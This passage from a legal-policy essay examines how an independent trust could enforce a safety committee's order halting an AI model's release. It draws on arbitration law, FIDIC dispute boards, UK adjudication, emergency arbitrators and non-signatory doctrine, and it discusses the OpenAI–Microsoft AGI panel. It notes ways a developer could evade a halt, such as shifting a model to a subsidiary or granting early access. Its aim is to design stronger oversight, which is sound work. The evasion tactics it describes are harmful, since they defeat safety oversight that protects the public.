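The first term would settle disputes like the one that could arise at OpenAI over what "safety and security" means. American courts normally decide whether an arbitration agreement covers a dispute, but they leave that question to the arbitrators if the contract clearly assigns it to them.

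Under the second term, the arbitrators defer to the committee. ICANN's bylaws direct arbitrators to defer to its board, and this deference helped ICANN defend its decision on .web. Experts often disagree about how dangerous an AI model is, so if the arbitrators had to decide that question afresh, the company could turn a simple case about disobedience into a long trial about the science.

The third term avoids the outcome of the .web case by giving the tribunal power to issue orders. Without it, the parties would depend on the tribunal's general powers, which can be broad. The American Arbitration Association's commercial rules let arbitrators order specific performance. In *Advanced Micro Devices v. Intel* (1994), the California Supreme Court upheld an award that gave AMD a permanent licence to technology in a disputed chip, although the contract had not promised one. ICANN's panels have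 narrower powers because they are limited to those listed in its bylaws.

Arbitration has advantages over a court for this kind of dispute. The hearing can be private, so the parties can discuss a model's dangerous capabilities without publishing them, and they can choose arbitrators who understand machine learning. The main disadvantage is that arbitrators cannot punish contempt, so a company that ignores their order faces no fine or jail until a court has turned the order into a judgment. Appointing the tribunal also normally takes weeks, so the Friday example would require some form of emergency relief.

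### Turning an award into a court judgment

Under Section 9 of the Federal Arbitration Act, if the parties agreed that a court could enter judgment on an arbitration award, either of them can apply within a year for an order confirming it. The court must grant the order unless it has a legal reason to set aside or correct the award. The award then has the same force as any other judgment, so a company that disobeys an order to stop is in contempt.

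Section 10 allows a court to set an award aside for corruption or fraud, evident partiality, serious procedural unfairness such as refusing to hear important evidence, or arbitrators exceeding their powers. An ordinary mistake about the facts or the law is not a ground, and the US Supreme Court held in *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008) that the parties cannot add grounds by contract. A developer that lost before the tribunal therefore could not ask a judge to reconsider whether the committee's order was sensible.

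The risk of "evident partiality" is another reason to use outside arbitrators. If a nonprofit or trust asked a court to enforce a committee's own order as an arbitration award, the company would point to the committee members' ties to that nonprofit or trust. The court might refuse to confirm the order because of those ties, or decide that it was never an award.

The winner must also choose the right court. In *Badgerow v. Walters* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the act does not itself give federal courts jurisdiction to confirm or set aside an award. The application must show another basis for jurisdiction, such as parties from different states. OpenAI's nonprofit and its PBC are both Delaware companies, so an application between them would normally belong in a state court. A Delaware judge would apply the federal act's standards unless the contract had chosen the state's arbitration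 statute.

### When the New York Convention applies

The New York Convention would give the winner more options. The United States applies the convention through a separate chapter of the Federal Arbitration Act, which gives federal courts jurisdiction and allows the winner three years to apply to have the award confirmed.

Many disputes between American companies fall outside that chapter. Under section 202, the convention does not cover an agreement entirely between US citizens unless their relationship involves property abroad, envisages performance or enforcement abroad, or has some other reasonable connection with a foreign country. A company counts as a US citizen if it is incorporated in the United States or has its main place of business there.

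Two appeals court decisions show when the convention applies to agreements between Americans. In *Jones v. Sea Tow* (1994), a boat ran aground off Long Island, and its American owners signed a salvage agreement that provided for arbitration in London under English law. The court held that the convention did not apply, because nothing else about the matter was foreign. In *Freudensprung v. Offshore Technical Services* (2004), an American worker and an American company had agreed on work off the coast of West Africa. The convention applied because the contract envisaged performance abroad.

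A developer and its parent therefore cannot bring themselves under the convention just by choosing London or Singapore for the hearing. They have a better argument if the contract requires the company to withhold a model from foreign markets, or to make a foreign subsidiary withdraw it. A dispute about a training run in Texas would probably fall outside the convention. Sections 9 and 10 would still apply, so the award could still be enforced, but the winner would probably need to go to a state court.

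Section 202 limits only American courts. A court in Ireland would treat an award made in California as a foreign award even if both parties were American. That could help enforce an award against a developer that provides its models to Europeans through an Irish company, as OpenAI does. The Irish company would also need to be bound by the arbitration agreement, which is a difficult question if it never signed.

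Article V of the convention lists seven grounds on which a court may refuse to enforce an award. The losing party has to prove any of the first five, while a court can raise the last two itself.

| Ground for refusal | How a developer might use it |
|---|---|
| A party lacked capacity, or the agreement was invalid | The contract unlawfully took decisions away from the company's board |
| A party had no proper notice or could not present its case | The tribunal gave the company only a few hours to answer |
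| The award goes beyond what the parties agreed to arbitrate | The release was a commercial matter, not a safety matter |
| The tribunal or its procedure departed from the agreement | An arbitrator had a financial interest that the contract prohibited |
| The award is not yet binding, or a court where it was made has set it aside | An appeal under the contract is still open |
| The law does not allow arbitration of the subject | Only a public regulator may decide whether a model is safe |
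| Enforcement would violate public policy | The order would stop the company from fixing a dangerous flaw |

Most of these arguments would be weak against a well-drafted contract. Section 122(18) of Delaware's corporation law answers much of the argument about the board's powers, and the model halt clause lets the company continue work needed to contain a danger. The argument about notice is more serious because a halt dispute is urgent. The contract should set a deadline for the company's response, and the tribunal should hold a fuller hearing soon after any urgent order. The argument that only regulators may judge safety misdescribes the case, since the arbitrators would decide whether the company had kept a promise.

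### Expert determination

In expert determination, a contract makes a named expert's answer to a defined question binding. Companies often use it after a merger to have an accountant settle the final price. It is usually quicker and cheaper than arbitration. The expert may not need to hold a hearing and can rely on personal knowledge.

Delaware's courts distinguish arbitration from expert determination by how much authority the parties gave the decision-maker. An arbitrator can usually resolve an entire legal claim and award a remedy, while an expert decides a specific matter, usually one of fact, within their field. *Penton Business Media Holdings v. Informa* (2018) concerned an agreement that sent disputes over tax benefits to an accounting firm, acting as an expert and not as an arbitrator. The Court of Chancery held that the firm could decide the accounting question, but that the court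 would decide what the contract meant.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Terrell v. Kiromic Biopharma* (2023), a dispute over a former director's stock options. The option agreement sent disputes about its interpretation to a committee of the company's own board, which makes the case closer to a safety committee's position than most cases on accountants. A company that wants a particular kind of procedure should name it in the contract, because only calling a committee's decision "final and binding" risks litigation over what the committee had authority to decide.

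Expert determination could work well for narrow technical questions. A contract might forbid release if a named laboratory found that the model could carry out a specified type of cyberattack without human help. If the company released the model anyway, the trust would sue for breach. The company could dispute the finding only in exceptional cases, by showing fraud or that the expert had answered the wrong question.

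Expert determination would work less well for a halt order as a whole. Whether a release is "safe enough" is partly a judgment about values, and a court might doubt that the parties meant a technical expert to decide it conclusively. An expert also cannot order the company to stop. The trust would have to sue in court for an injunction, and it could not enforce the expert's finding as an arbitral award under section 9 or the New York Convention. The best contract might therefore have an expert settle technical facts and an arbitral tribunal issue orders.

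### The OpenAI–Microsoft expert panel

Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). In October 2025, the two companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI (Microsoft, 2025), so OpenAI could no longer end those rights by its declaration alone.

The companies did not publish the panel's membership, its procedure or the definition of AGI it would apply, so it is unclear whether a court would have classed the process as expert determination or arbitration. The definition would have mattered most. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how it had changed. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to a report in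 The Information that Willison cites, a 2023 agreement instead required OpenAI's systems to be able to generate about $100 billion in profits. An accountant could check a financial test of that kind much more easily than a panel could apply the charter's definition.

The clause is probably no longer in force. OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2026 that the definition and process were unchanged, but they amended their agreement again on 27 April. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would be non-exclusive and last until 2032, and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Willison inferred that the clause no longer applied, and iClarified's *Microsoft and OpenAI Revise Partnership, Remove AGI Clause and Exclusivity* (2026) reported its removal as a fact.

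The panel's verification of AGI may still affect when Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end. Under the 2025 terms, those rights were to last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. The April announcement covers models and products but not research, and the contract is not public.

If the panel has been abolished, it lasted six months, and there is no public record that it considered a declaration. The two companies could abolish it because they were the only parties to the contract and nobody else had a right to object. Both wanted more commercial certainty. A developer and an investor could cancel a halt clause just as easily if both came to see it as an obstacle to revenue. The model halt clause guards against this by requiring the trust's consent to any change.

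## Construction dispute boards and emergency arbitrators

Even a halt clause that the parties cannot quietly cancel needs a tribunal to enforce it, and an ordinary arbitration can take a year or more. By then the model in the Friday example would be on sale or out of date. Construction companies have long faced a similar problem with unpaid bills, because a contractor may go bankrupt while waiting years for its money. Many of their contracts therefore provide for a decision that binds both sides immediately and that a tribunal can correct later. Arbitration institutions also offer emergency arbitrators, who can rule before the full tribunal is formed.

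### Binding but not final

Many large international building projects use the Red Book, a standard contract from the International Federation of Consulting Engineers (FIDIC). It provides for a dispute board, usually of one or three people who know the industry. Under the 1999 edition, either side can refer a dispute to the board, which has 84 days to decide it.

The board's decision binds both parties immediately, and they must "promptly give effect to it". A party that disagrees has 28 days to send a notice of dissatisfaction. If neither party sends one, the decision becomes final. If either does, the decision remains binding but not final, so both parties must obey it even though arbitrators can later examine the whole dispute afresh and change the result. Conventus Law (2016) calls this principle "pay now, argue later".

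A contract could give a halt order the same status, so that the company would have to stop the release first and argue afterwards about whether the committee was right.

### Six and a half years to enforce a decision

The leading case on these decisions is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *PT Perusahaan Gas Negara (Persero) TBK v CRW Joint Operation* (2015). In 2006 PGN, an Indonesian gas company, hired a group of contractors called CRW to build a pipeline. Their contract was a modified version of the 1999 Red Book. CRW claimed payment for extra work, and in November 2008 the dispute board decided that PGN owed it about $17.3 million. PGN sent a notice of dissatisfaction the next day and did not pay.

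CRW began an arbitration in February 2009, asking only for an order that PGN pay the amount the board had decided. It won that November, but the arbitrators had not considered whether the board's decision was correct. Singapore's High Court set the award aside for that reason, and the Court of Appeal agreed in July 2011.

CRW started a second arbitration that October. This time it asked the arbitrators to decide the whole dispute and to order PGN to pay in the meantime. They ordered payment in an interim award in May 2013. PGN still refused to pay and went back to court.

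In May 2015, six and a half years after the board's decision, the Court of Appeal ruled for CRW by two judges to one. The majority held that the contract imposed a separate duty to comply promptly with a board decision, whether or not the decision was right. PGN's objections to the amount were therefore no defence. If PGN wanted arbitrators to review the amount, it had to bring its own claim.

The arbitrators had already rejected two of CRW's nine heads of claim by the time the court ruled. That did not affect the interim award, because the award dealt only with whether PGN had to pay in the meantime. If CRW turned out to have received too much, the arbitrators could order it to return the excess.

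The court also rejected the argument that CRW could only claim damages for late payment. Damages would have given CRW little more than interest and defeated the purpose of a prompt decision.

The court distinguished CRW's award from a provisional order, such as one that keeps things as they are while a case continues. Singapore's arbitration statute does not treat provisional orders as awards. The trust may therefore get nothing stronger than a provisional order if the halt clause only lets arbitrators preserve the status quo. If the clause instead requires the company to obey a halt notice until the arbitrators lift it, the trust can ask for an award on that duty.

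### The gap in the contract and the 2017 revision

Much of the delay came from an omission in the Red Book. Clause 20.7 let a party go straight to arbitration if the other side disobeyed a final decision, but did not mention decisions that were binding but not final. Nael Bunni, a professor who has written about the FIDIC contracts, called this a gap and thought the unpaid party could only claim damages for breach. Christopher Seppälä, who had helped draft an earlier version of the clause, replied that the drafters had thought the answer too obvious to write down.

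The court agreed with Seppälä. On the alternative reading, CRW would have had to go back to the board and ask whether PGN had to obey the board's first decision. It might then have waited for another notice of dissatisfaction and a period for settlement talks. These steps could have taken 168 days before any arbitration began.

FIDIC made the same point in guidance in 2013 and rewrote the contract in 2017. Pinsent Masons' *How the FIDIC Red Book handles enforcing dispute adjudication board decisions* quotes the new clause 21.7, which lets a party refer a failure to comply with any board decision "directly to arbitration". The arbitrators can use an expedited procedure to enforce the decision through an interim measure or an award, and both sides keep their right to argue about the underlying dispute.

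Pinsent Masons also describes remedies that do not depend on a tribunal. A contractor can suspend work if the employer ignores the board, and an employer can draw on the contractor's performance security, which is usually a bank guarantee. An AI developer could similarly give the trust a guarantee that pays out if the developer releases a model during a halt. The trust would get the money quickly, though the developer could try to recover it by arguing that the sum was a penalty.

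Enforcement remains a weakness of dispute boards. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports figures from a survey, apparently Nazzini and Macedo Moreira (2024), *2024 Dispute Boards International Survey*. Of the organisations surveyed, 43 per cent said they had left dispute boards out of their contracts because of a lack of enforceability, and 63 per cent thought the industry would benefit from an international treaty on enforcing the boards' decisions. A board's decision normally has to become part of an arbitral award before the winner can enforce it under the New York Convention.

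### Adjudication under British law

In Britain, section 108 of the *Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996* creates a similar procedure by letting a party to a construction contract refer a dispute to an adjudicator at any time. The contract must set a timetable that aims to put an adjudicator in place within seven days. The adjudicator then has 28 days to decide, and can take up to 14 more if the party that brought the dispute agrees. A longer extension needs both parties' consent.

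The decision binds the parties until a court, an arbitral tribunal or their own agreement finally settles the dispute. If a contract omits these terms, the *Scheme for Construction Contracts (England and Wales) Regulations 1998* supplies them. The act applies to construction work in England, Wales or Scotland whatever law governs the contract, so the parties cannot avoid it by choosing foreign law.

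The first important test was *Macob v. Morrison* in 1999. An adjudicator had ordered Morrison, a construction company, to pay its subcontractor Macob. Morrison argued that the decision was invalid because the adjudicator had acted unfairly, and that the dispute belonged in arbitration. Mr Justice Dyson rejected both arguments and enforced the decision. He reasoned that Parliament had wanted a quick provisional decision that the parties would obey until the dispute was finally resolved.

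Dyson thought a court should normally enforce an adjudicator's order to pay through a money judgment, not an injunction. He added that different considerations would apply if the adjudicator ordered something other than payment, such as a return to a building site. A halt order would be an order of that second kind, so a similar statute for AI developers should state expressly that a court can enforce it by injunction.

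Courts have enforced most adjudicators' decisions. In *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom*, Nazzini and Godhe (2024) counted 219 reported enforcement judgments from England's specialist construction court since October 2011. The court enforced 77 per cent of the decisions in full and 3 per cent in part. The most common successful objections were that the adjudicator had lacked jurisdiction or had treated a party unfairly. These figures probably understate how often winners get paid, because they leave out losers who paid without contesting the decision in court.

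The procedure is fast but often takes longer than the statutory 28 days. In the survey by Nazzini and Godhe, 48 per cent of respondents said that cases typically took 29 to 42 days, and another 32 per cent said they took longer, although the England and Wales Court of Appeal (2018) described adjudications as "generally completed within 28 days". Ten bodies that appoint adjudicators received 2,264 cases in the year to April 2024, the highest number on record.

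Most losing parties also seem to accept the result. About half of the respondents said that none of their adjudicated disputes had gone on to court or arbitration in the past year, and another 18 per cent said that fewer than 5 per cent had. The 166 respondents mostly worked in the field and chose to take part, so they may view adjudication favourably. Some losing parties may also have given up because going to court or arbitration would have cost too much.

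### What statute adds to contract

A FIDIC board and a British adjudicator make the same kind of decision, but the winner's position differs a good deal.

| | FIDIC dispute board | British adjudicator |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty to obey | The contract | The contract, with terms that statute requires |
| Time to decide | 84 days | 28 days, with limited extensions |
| If the contract omits the procedure | No right to a board | Regulations supply it |
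| If the loser refuses to comply | Usually arbitration, then a court | A court directly |
| Scope | Any project whose parties choose it | Construction work in Britain, with some exceptions |

The most valuable addition is direct access to a court. CRW needed two arbitrations and repeated court hearings to establish that PGN had to obey the board before arguing about the merits. Macob obtained the equivalent ruling from one judge within weeks, because an Act of Parliament had already fixed the decision's legal effect. The comparison slightly overstates the Act's advantage, since Macob's dispute was domestic and was heard by a specialist court.

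Statute also protects the weaker party during negotiations. A contractor that needs work might agree to leave out a dispute board, and a trust that depends on a developer's goodwill might accept a weak halt clause. British employers cannot contract out of section 108. A law on halt orders could work the same way, supplying a standard clause whenever a developer's own contract fell short.

Legislators can still weaken such a right by narrowing its scope. The 1996 act excludes several kinds of work, including installing plant at sites used mainly for nuclear processing or power generation. AI developers would probably seek exceptions too, perhaps for training or internal use.

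Neither procedure would produce a decision before Monday. But in the Friday example the safety committee has already decided, so the adjudicator could use the 28 days to review the halt while it is in force. The remaining problem is how to make management obey over the weekend.

### How to get an emergency arbitrator

Since the 2000s, arbitration institutions have offered to appoint a single emergency arbitrator to rule on urgent requests until the full tribunal is in place. The tribunal can later confirm, change or cancel the emergency arbitrator's orders.

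The applicant sends the institution a request, usually with a fee and an explanation of why the matter cannot wait. Under the American Arbitration Association's commercial rules, the association appoints an emergency arbitrator within one business day. The arbitrator then has two business days to set a timetable, but the rules set no deadline for a ruling. The applicant must show that it will suffer immediate and irreparable loss without emergency relief.

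The Singapore International Arbitration Centre's 2025 rules would work better over a weekend. The centre aims to appoint an emergency arbitrator within 24 hours, and the arbitrator must normally rule within 14 days. An applicant can also request a preliminary order, without warning the other side, to stop that side from defeating the main request. The arbitrator decides whether to grant the preliminary order within 24 hours of being appointed.

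In the Friday example, if the trust applied that evening, an institution that counts business days might not appoint an emergency arbitrator until Monday or Tuesday, after the release. American companies can choose the Singapore rules and still hold the arbitration in the United States, or they can write a 24-hour deadline into their own contract.

### *Yahoo v. Microsoft* and *Amazon v. Future Retail*

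Cleary Gottlieb's *International Arbitration Trends and Topics for 2026* notes that the party who wins an emergency arbitrator's order will generally need a domestic court to enforce it unless the loser complies voluntarily. The order's effect then depends on whether courts are willing to enforce it, and two well-known cases had different outcomes.

Yahoo had agreed to move its search advertising onto Microsoft's platform, but in 2013 it paused the move in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Microsoft obtained an emergency arbitrator's award ordering Yahoo to resume the work. Yahoo argued in a federal court in New York that the arbitrator had granted final relief when he could grant only temporary relief. The judge confirmed the award in October 2013, about a week after the arbitrator made it. The judge reasoned that an urgent order would mean little if the winner could not enforce it immediately.

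The case helps a trust, since the arbitrator ordered a technology company to carry out an operational promise, not just pay money. But other American judges need not follow it. In *Chinmax v. Alere* (2011), a federal judge in California declined to review an emergency arbitrator's order because it was not final. A halt contract could reduce this risk by describing an emergency ruling as a final decision on the single question of whether the company must obey the notice while the dispute continues.

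The Indian case went much more slowly. Amazon had invested in Future Coupons, a shareholder in the supermarket operator Future Retail, and its agreements limited Future Retail's freedom to sell the supermarkets to certain competitors. In August 2020 Future announced a sale to one of them, Reliance, for about $3.4 billion. Amazon applied to the Singapore centre on 5 October, and on 25 October an emergency arbitrator ordered Future to stop the sale. Future treated the order as having no legal force and kept seeking approval for the deal.

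In August 2021 India's Supreme Court held that the order was enforceable under Indian arbitration law, and that a company which had agreed to the centre's rules could not take part in the emergency procedure and then ignore the result. But the ruling came more than nine months after the order, and Amazon still lost most of what it had been trying to protect. Early in 2022 Reliance took over hundreds of Future's stores through their leases without completing the sale, and Future Retail entered insolvency proceedings later that year.

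A developer could similarly get around an emergency order that forbade only a model's "release", for example by giving large customers early access, so the order should cover early access too.

### England's peremptory orders

England's Arbitration Act 2025 strengthened emergency arbitration for proceedings that began on or after 1 August 2025. Section 8 lets emergency arbitrators issue what Cleary Gottlieb describes as enforceable peremptory orders. If a party disobeys an emergency arbitrator's order without good reason, the arbitrator can repeat the order with a deadline. If the party misses the deadline, the High Court can order it to comply, and disobeying the court is contempt.

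The act settles an issue that Amazon had to take to India's Supreme Court. It also gives the judge a narrow task, because the arbitrator has already considered whether to make the order. But the company can disobey twice before a judge becomes involved. Even if each stage took only a few hours, the process would be hard to finish over a weekend. The process would work better against a hosted model, which the company could still withdraw on Tuesday or Wednesday.

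### The Friday example, hour by hour

Suppose the developer has signed a halt contract with an independent trust. The committee issues its notice on Friday afternoon, and the chief executive refuses at 5 pm. The release is due at 9 am on Monday, so the trust has 64 hours to act. The table assumes that the trust has lawyers ready and that the contract uses the Singapore emergency rules. The court times are estimates.

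| Time | Emergency arbitrator | Court restraining order | Standing clause that the halt holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 5 pm (hour 0) | Lawyers prepare the request | Lawyers prepare a claim and call the court's emergency contact | The company must already obey the notice |
| Friday, 11 pm (hour 6) | The trust files, pays the fee and asks for a preliminary order | The trust files and alerts the company's lawyers | The company may ask the tribunal to lift the halt |
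| Saturday, noon (hour 19) | The institution looks for an arbitrator | A judge hears both sides by video | The halt continues |
| Saturday, 11 pm (hour 30) | The institution should have appointed an arbitrator | The judge has probably ruled | The halt continues |
| Sunday, 11 pm (hour 54) | The arbitrator should have decided on a preliminary order | The company's executives have the order and risk contempt | The halt continues unless the tribunal has lifted it |
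| Monday, 9 am (hour 64) | A release would breach any order, but there is no contempt without a court | A release would be contempt | A release would breach the contract, but there is no contempt without a court |

The emergency arbitrator might rule with ten hours to spare, but only through a preliminary order made without hearing the company. A court might hesitate to enforce it. The full emergency ruling could take another two weeks, so this route alone is too slow unless the company cooperates.

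A temporary restraining order from a court is the best protection over the weekend. In Delaware, the trust would have to show a plausible claim, an imminent harm that money could not repair, and that refusing the order would hurt it more than granting the order would hurt the company. The judge could order the company to stop for a short period until a fuller hearing. The contract should expressly let the trust go to court before the arbitrators are in place. Otherwise the company might use up part of Saturday arguing that the trust had promised to arbitrate.

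Under a standing clause, the company must seek permission to restart, so the trust does not have to seek a stop order. The halt continues even if the tribunal is slow to form. But a chief executive willing to defy the committee might also defy the clause. The trust would then still need a judge, though it would have a simpler case to prove.

The trust should therefore have both the clause and the right to go to court. An emergency arbitrator could then help the company more than the trust, since the company could ask for a quick ruling to lift a halt it considered unjustified.

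Chevron's merger with Hess shows how arbitration can delay a transaction without an injunction. Chevron agreed in October 2023 to buy Hess in a deal worth $53 billion. Exxon and the Chinese company CNOOC claimed a right of first refusal over Hess's share of an oilfield off Guyana. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the arbitration became the only remaining condition preventing the merger from closing, and nobody seems to have asked a court for interim measures. The arbitrators ruled for Hess in July 2025, and Chevron completed the merger almost immediately.

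The companies complied because their own deal depended on the outcome. A developer could arrange something similar by making an investor's payment, or a large customer's obligation to buy, conditional on having no unresolved halt notice. Management would then lose money by releasing early, even if the trust never got to court.

### The cost of a wrongful halt

Exxon and CNOOC lost, so their claim had delayed a merger they had no right to prevent. A halt order can also be wrong, because the committee might misread a test, or a member might have a grudge or a link to a competitor.

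Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $3.65 billion in its first year, or $10 million a day. A ten-day halt would delay $100 million of revenue. The company would recover some of it later, but might lose the rest if customers moved to a competitor. A delay could also harm the public, for example if the model would have helped companies repair security flaws.

A halt that costs $100 million is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of $1 billion in harm by more than ten percentage points. If the possible harm is $10 billion, a reduction of just over one percentage point is enough. These figures leave out deaths and injuries, and nobody can yet estimate the probabilities very precisely, but they suggest why a short halt, which costs less, needs less evidence than a long one.

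A dispute board's mistake is easier to correct than a mistaken halt order, because the contractor can return the money with interest, while a developer can't get back ten days of lost time. The usual legal protection is security, which is money or a guarantee that the claimant provides in case the order turns out to be wrong. American federal courts normally require it before they grant a temporary restraining order, and an emergency arbitrator can require it too.

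The US Supreme Court wrote in *W.R. Grace v. Local Union 759* (1983) that a party harmed by a mistaken injunction has no claim for damages without a bond. Delaware's highest court held in *Guzzetta v. Service Corporation of Westover Hills* (2010) that the amount of the bond also limits what that party can recover. A developer would therefore ask for a bond of the full $100 million. Few independent trusts could provide that, and a judge who insisted on it would in effect refuse the order.

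The parties could deal with this in advance by agreeing in the contract on a modest sum, such as $1 million, and the developer could pay for insurance that covers it. A judge might not feel bound by the figure, but would have good reason to respect what a large company had accepted with legal advice. The developer would bear most of the risk of a mistaken halt, which is reasonable because it earns the profits from release and can reduce the risk by giving the committee good evidence early.

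A time limit would protect the developer better than a large bond. The committee's notice could bind the developer for ten days without anyone else's approval, then lapse unless the tribunal extended it. The trust would need only reasonable grounds for the first ten days, but stronger evidence for each extension. This is stricter than the model halt clause, which lets the committee renew a 30-day halt itself. The stricter rule suits a standing clause because the developer must stay halted while it disputes the halt.

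The company must not benefit from delay. If it refused to appoint its arbitrator or withheld test results, the ten days should stop running until it cooperated. The tribunal should also be able to lift a halt early, perhaps within 48 hours, if the committee acted in bad faith or named the wrong model.

Committee members also need protection from personal liability, or they may avoid issuing any notice that could cost the company $100 million. Section 108 of the *Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996* requires construction contracts to protect adjudicators from liability for anything they do in their role, unless they act in bad faith. A halt contract could give committee members and the trust the same protection.

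## Parties who never agreed to arbitrate

A halt contract has two parties, the developer and the trust, but a model's release usually depends on other companies. A subsidiary may operate the model, a cloud provider may host it, and partners may resell it. If these companies have not agreed to arbitrate, the trust usually cannot bring them before the tribunal, because arbitrators get their authority from the parties' consent.

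Courts sometimes enforce an arbitration agreement against a person or company that did not sign it (a non-signatory) because of how the non-signatory behaved or how closely it was tied to a company that did sign.

### Exceptions to the rule of consent

American courts apply the ordinary law of contract and agency to decide who must arbitrate. The Ninth Circuit's *Comer v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006) lists five grounds for binding a non-signatory: incorporation by reference, assumption, agency, alter ego and estoppel. The court also said that third-party beneficiaries can enforce an arbitration agreement. A federal judge in Texas used nearly the same list in April 2026, according to Haynes Boone's *Arbitration in the Fifth* (2026).

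Incorporation by reference is the simplest ground. A company signs a second contract that adopts the terms of the first, including its arbitration clause.

A company assumes a contract when its conduct shows it has accepted the obligations. The International Bar Association's *Liability and arbitration obligations of non-signatories to contracts* notes that other documents can also be evidence of this. If a developer's subsidiary regularly sent test results to the safety committee and paused work whenever it received a halt notice, the trust could argue that the subsidiary had assumed the halt contract.

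Agency applies when one company signs on behalf of another, or when a company leads people to believe that another speaks for it. LexisNexis' *Apparent authority to compel arbitration* (2026) describes a New York case, *Sucafina v. Green Coffee*, about a parent company that had not signed an arbitration agreement. The judge accepted that owning a subsidiary does not make the subsidiary an agent, but found that the parent itself had given the other side reasonable grounds to think it was involved.

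Estoppel prevents a company from claiming direct benefits from a contract while rejecting its arbitration clause. In *Comer*, a pension plan member sued Smith Barney, the plan's investment adviser, which tried to hold him to the arbitration clauses in its agreements with the plan. The court refused because he was relying on federal pension law and had never tried to enforce those agreements. A cloud provider would have a similar defense against the trust, since the provider's income comes from its own contract with the developer.

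Under the alter ego doctrine, a court ignores the legal separation between two companies, usually because one dominated the other and abused the separation. Delaware's courts apply a demanding test, which full ownership or shared directors do not satisfy. The trust would have a much better case if the developer moved a model to an empty subsidiary over the weekend to escape a halt order.

Claimants can also trigger these doctrines through their own allegations. The Ninth Circuit (2026) sent a lawsuit to arbitration even though neither the plaintiffs nor the defendants asking for arbitration had signed the loan agreement that contained the arbitration clause. The plaintiffs had alleged in their complaint that the defendants were alter egos of one another. One alleged alter ego, Cobra Finance, had signed the agreement, so the court let the others use its clause.

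### Outsiders who wanted to arbitrate

In both of the main American decisions, outsiders asked for arbitration after someone had sued them. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Arthur Andersen LLP v. Carlisle* (2009), three men wanted to reduce the tax on the sale of their construction-equipment company. Their accountants, Arthur Andersen, introduced them to Bricolage Capital, an investment firm that offered a tax shelter. The men set up companies for the purpose, and those companies signed agreements with Bricolage that sent disputes to arbitration.

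After the tax authorities found the shelter illegal, the men sued Bricolage, Arthur Andersen, a law firm and several others. Arthur Andersen and the other defendants who had not signed the arbitration agreement asked the judge to pause the lawsuit so that the claims could go to arbitration. An appeals court held that non-signers could never make such a request.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6–3. State law has long let outsiders enforce some contracts and let parties enforce some contracts against outsiders. The court found nothing in the Federal Arbitration Act that prevents states from treating arbitration clauses the same way. But it did not decide whether Arthur Andersen could use the clause, and it conceded that courts may have applied estoppel somewhat loosely.

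*GE Energy v. Outokumpu* raised the same question under the New York Convention. A predecessor of Outokumpu, a steel producer, had bought equipment for an Alabama plant under contracts requiring arbitration. When motors at the plant failed, Outokumpu sued GE Energy, the French subcontractor that had built them. GE Energy sought arbitration, but an appeals court held that the convention covers only parties who signed the arbitration agreement.

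In June 2020, all nine justices of the US Supreme Court held that the New York Convention does not prevent non-signatories from enforcing arbitration agreements. SCOTUSblog's *Justices reject limitations on enforcement of arbitration agreements by nonsignatory businesses* (2020) explains that the convention sets minimum duties and does not address non-signatories, so member states can apply more generous rules. The justices had seemed divided at the hearing over whether GE Energy, the non-signatory in the case, should win, and they left that question to the appeals court. Justice Sotomayor added that any rule a court applied must reflect consent to arbitrate.

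The appeals court then decided the case on the wording of the contracts. Carnes and Bloom (2022), in *Outokumpu Stainless USA, LLC, et al v. Coverteam SAS*, pointed out that the contracts defined "Seller" to include subcontractors and that an attached list of preferred suppliers named GE Energy. Outokumpu had therefore agreed to arbitrate with GE Energy, so the judges did not need estoppel.

This drafting technique would not show that a cloud provider had agreed to arbitrate disputes over a halt order. If the developer and the trust defined "the company" to include the provider, that would prove only that the two of them were willing to arbitrate with it.

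California's highest court has since taken a stricter view of outsiders who try to enforce an arbitration agreement. In *Ford Motor Warranty Cases* (Corrigan, 2025), car buyers had signed arbitration clauses with their dealers and then sued Ford over alleged defects, and Ford tried to use the dealers' clauses. The unanimous court answered that the buyers and Ford "have not agreed to anything", according to At the Lectern's *Red light for car manufacturer arbitration* (2025).

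### Pakistan's refusal in *Dallah*

In *Dallah*, the outsider, Pakistan's government, did not want to arbitrate. Most companies would take the same position if the trust tried to enforce a halt order against them. Dallah, a company that served pilgrims in Saudi Arabia, negotiated with the government in 1995 to house Pakistani pilgrims. But the final agreement in 1996, which contained an arbitration clause, was between Dallah and a trust that Pakistan's president had set up by decree. That trust ceased to exist in December 1996, when the decrees lapsed.

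Dallah started an arbitration in Paris against the government itself in 1998 and won about $20.6 million in 2006. It then asked the English courts to enforce the award. The UK Supreme Court refused in *Dallah Real Estate and Tourism Holding Company v The Ministry of Religious Affairs* (2010) because the government had never become a party to the agreement.

The arbitrators had already ruled that the government was a party, but the court decided the question for itself, because arbitrators cannot give themselves authority over someone who never consented. The judges emphasised that Dallah had legal advice throughout and had dealt with the government before signing with a separate trust. They took this as evidence that both sides had deliberately left the government out.

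Three months later, on 17 February 2011, the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the same award (Allen & Overy, *Directly opposing decisions from UK Supreme Court and Paris Court of Appeal*, 2011). The award was therefore valid in France but unenforceable in the United Kingdom, although both courts had applied French law to the same evidence. Cuniberti's *Dallah, Part 2* (2011) explains that the French judges gave more weight to the government's part in the negotiations, its letters about how to carry out the agreement, and an official's letter ending it.

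American courts would probably also decide for themselves whether someone had agreed to arbitrate. In *First Options v. Kaplan* (1995), arbitrators had made an award against a couple who had not personally signed the arbitration agreement, though their investment company had. The US Supreme Court held that judges decide this question independently unless the person clearly left it to the arbitrators.

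A trust should have a developer's subsidiary sign a one-page arbitration agreement at the beginning, rather than rely on arbitrators to find that the subsidiary belongs in the case. Otherwise, the developer could obey the arbitrators' decision in one country and resist it in another. The dispute could also take years: Dallah lost in London more than twelve years after it started the arbitration.

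### The outsiders in the Friday example

Suppose that only the developer's parent company and the trust have signed the halt contract.

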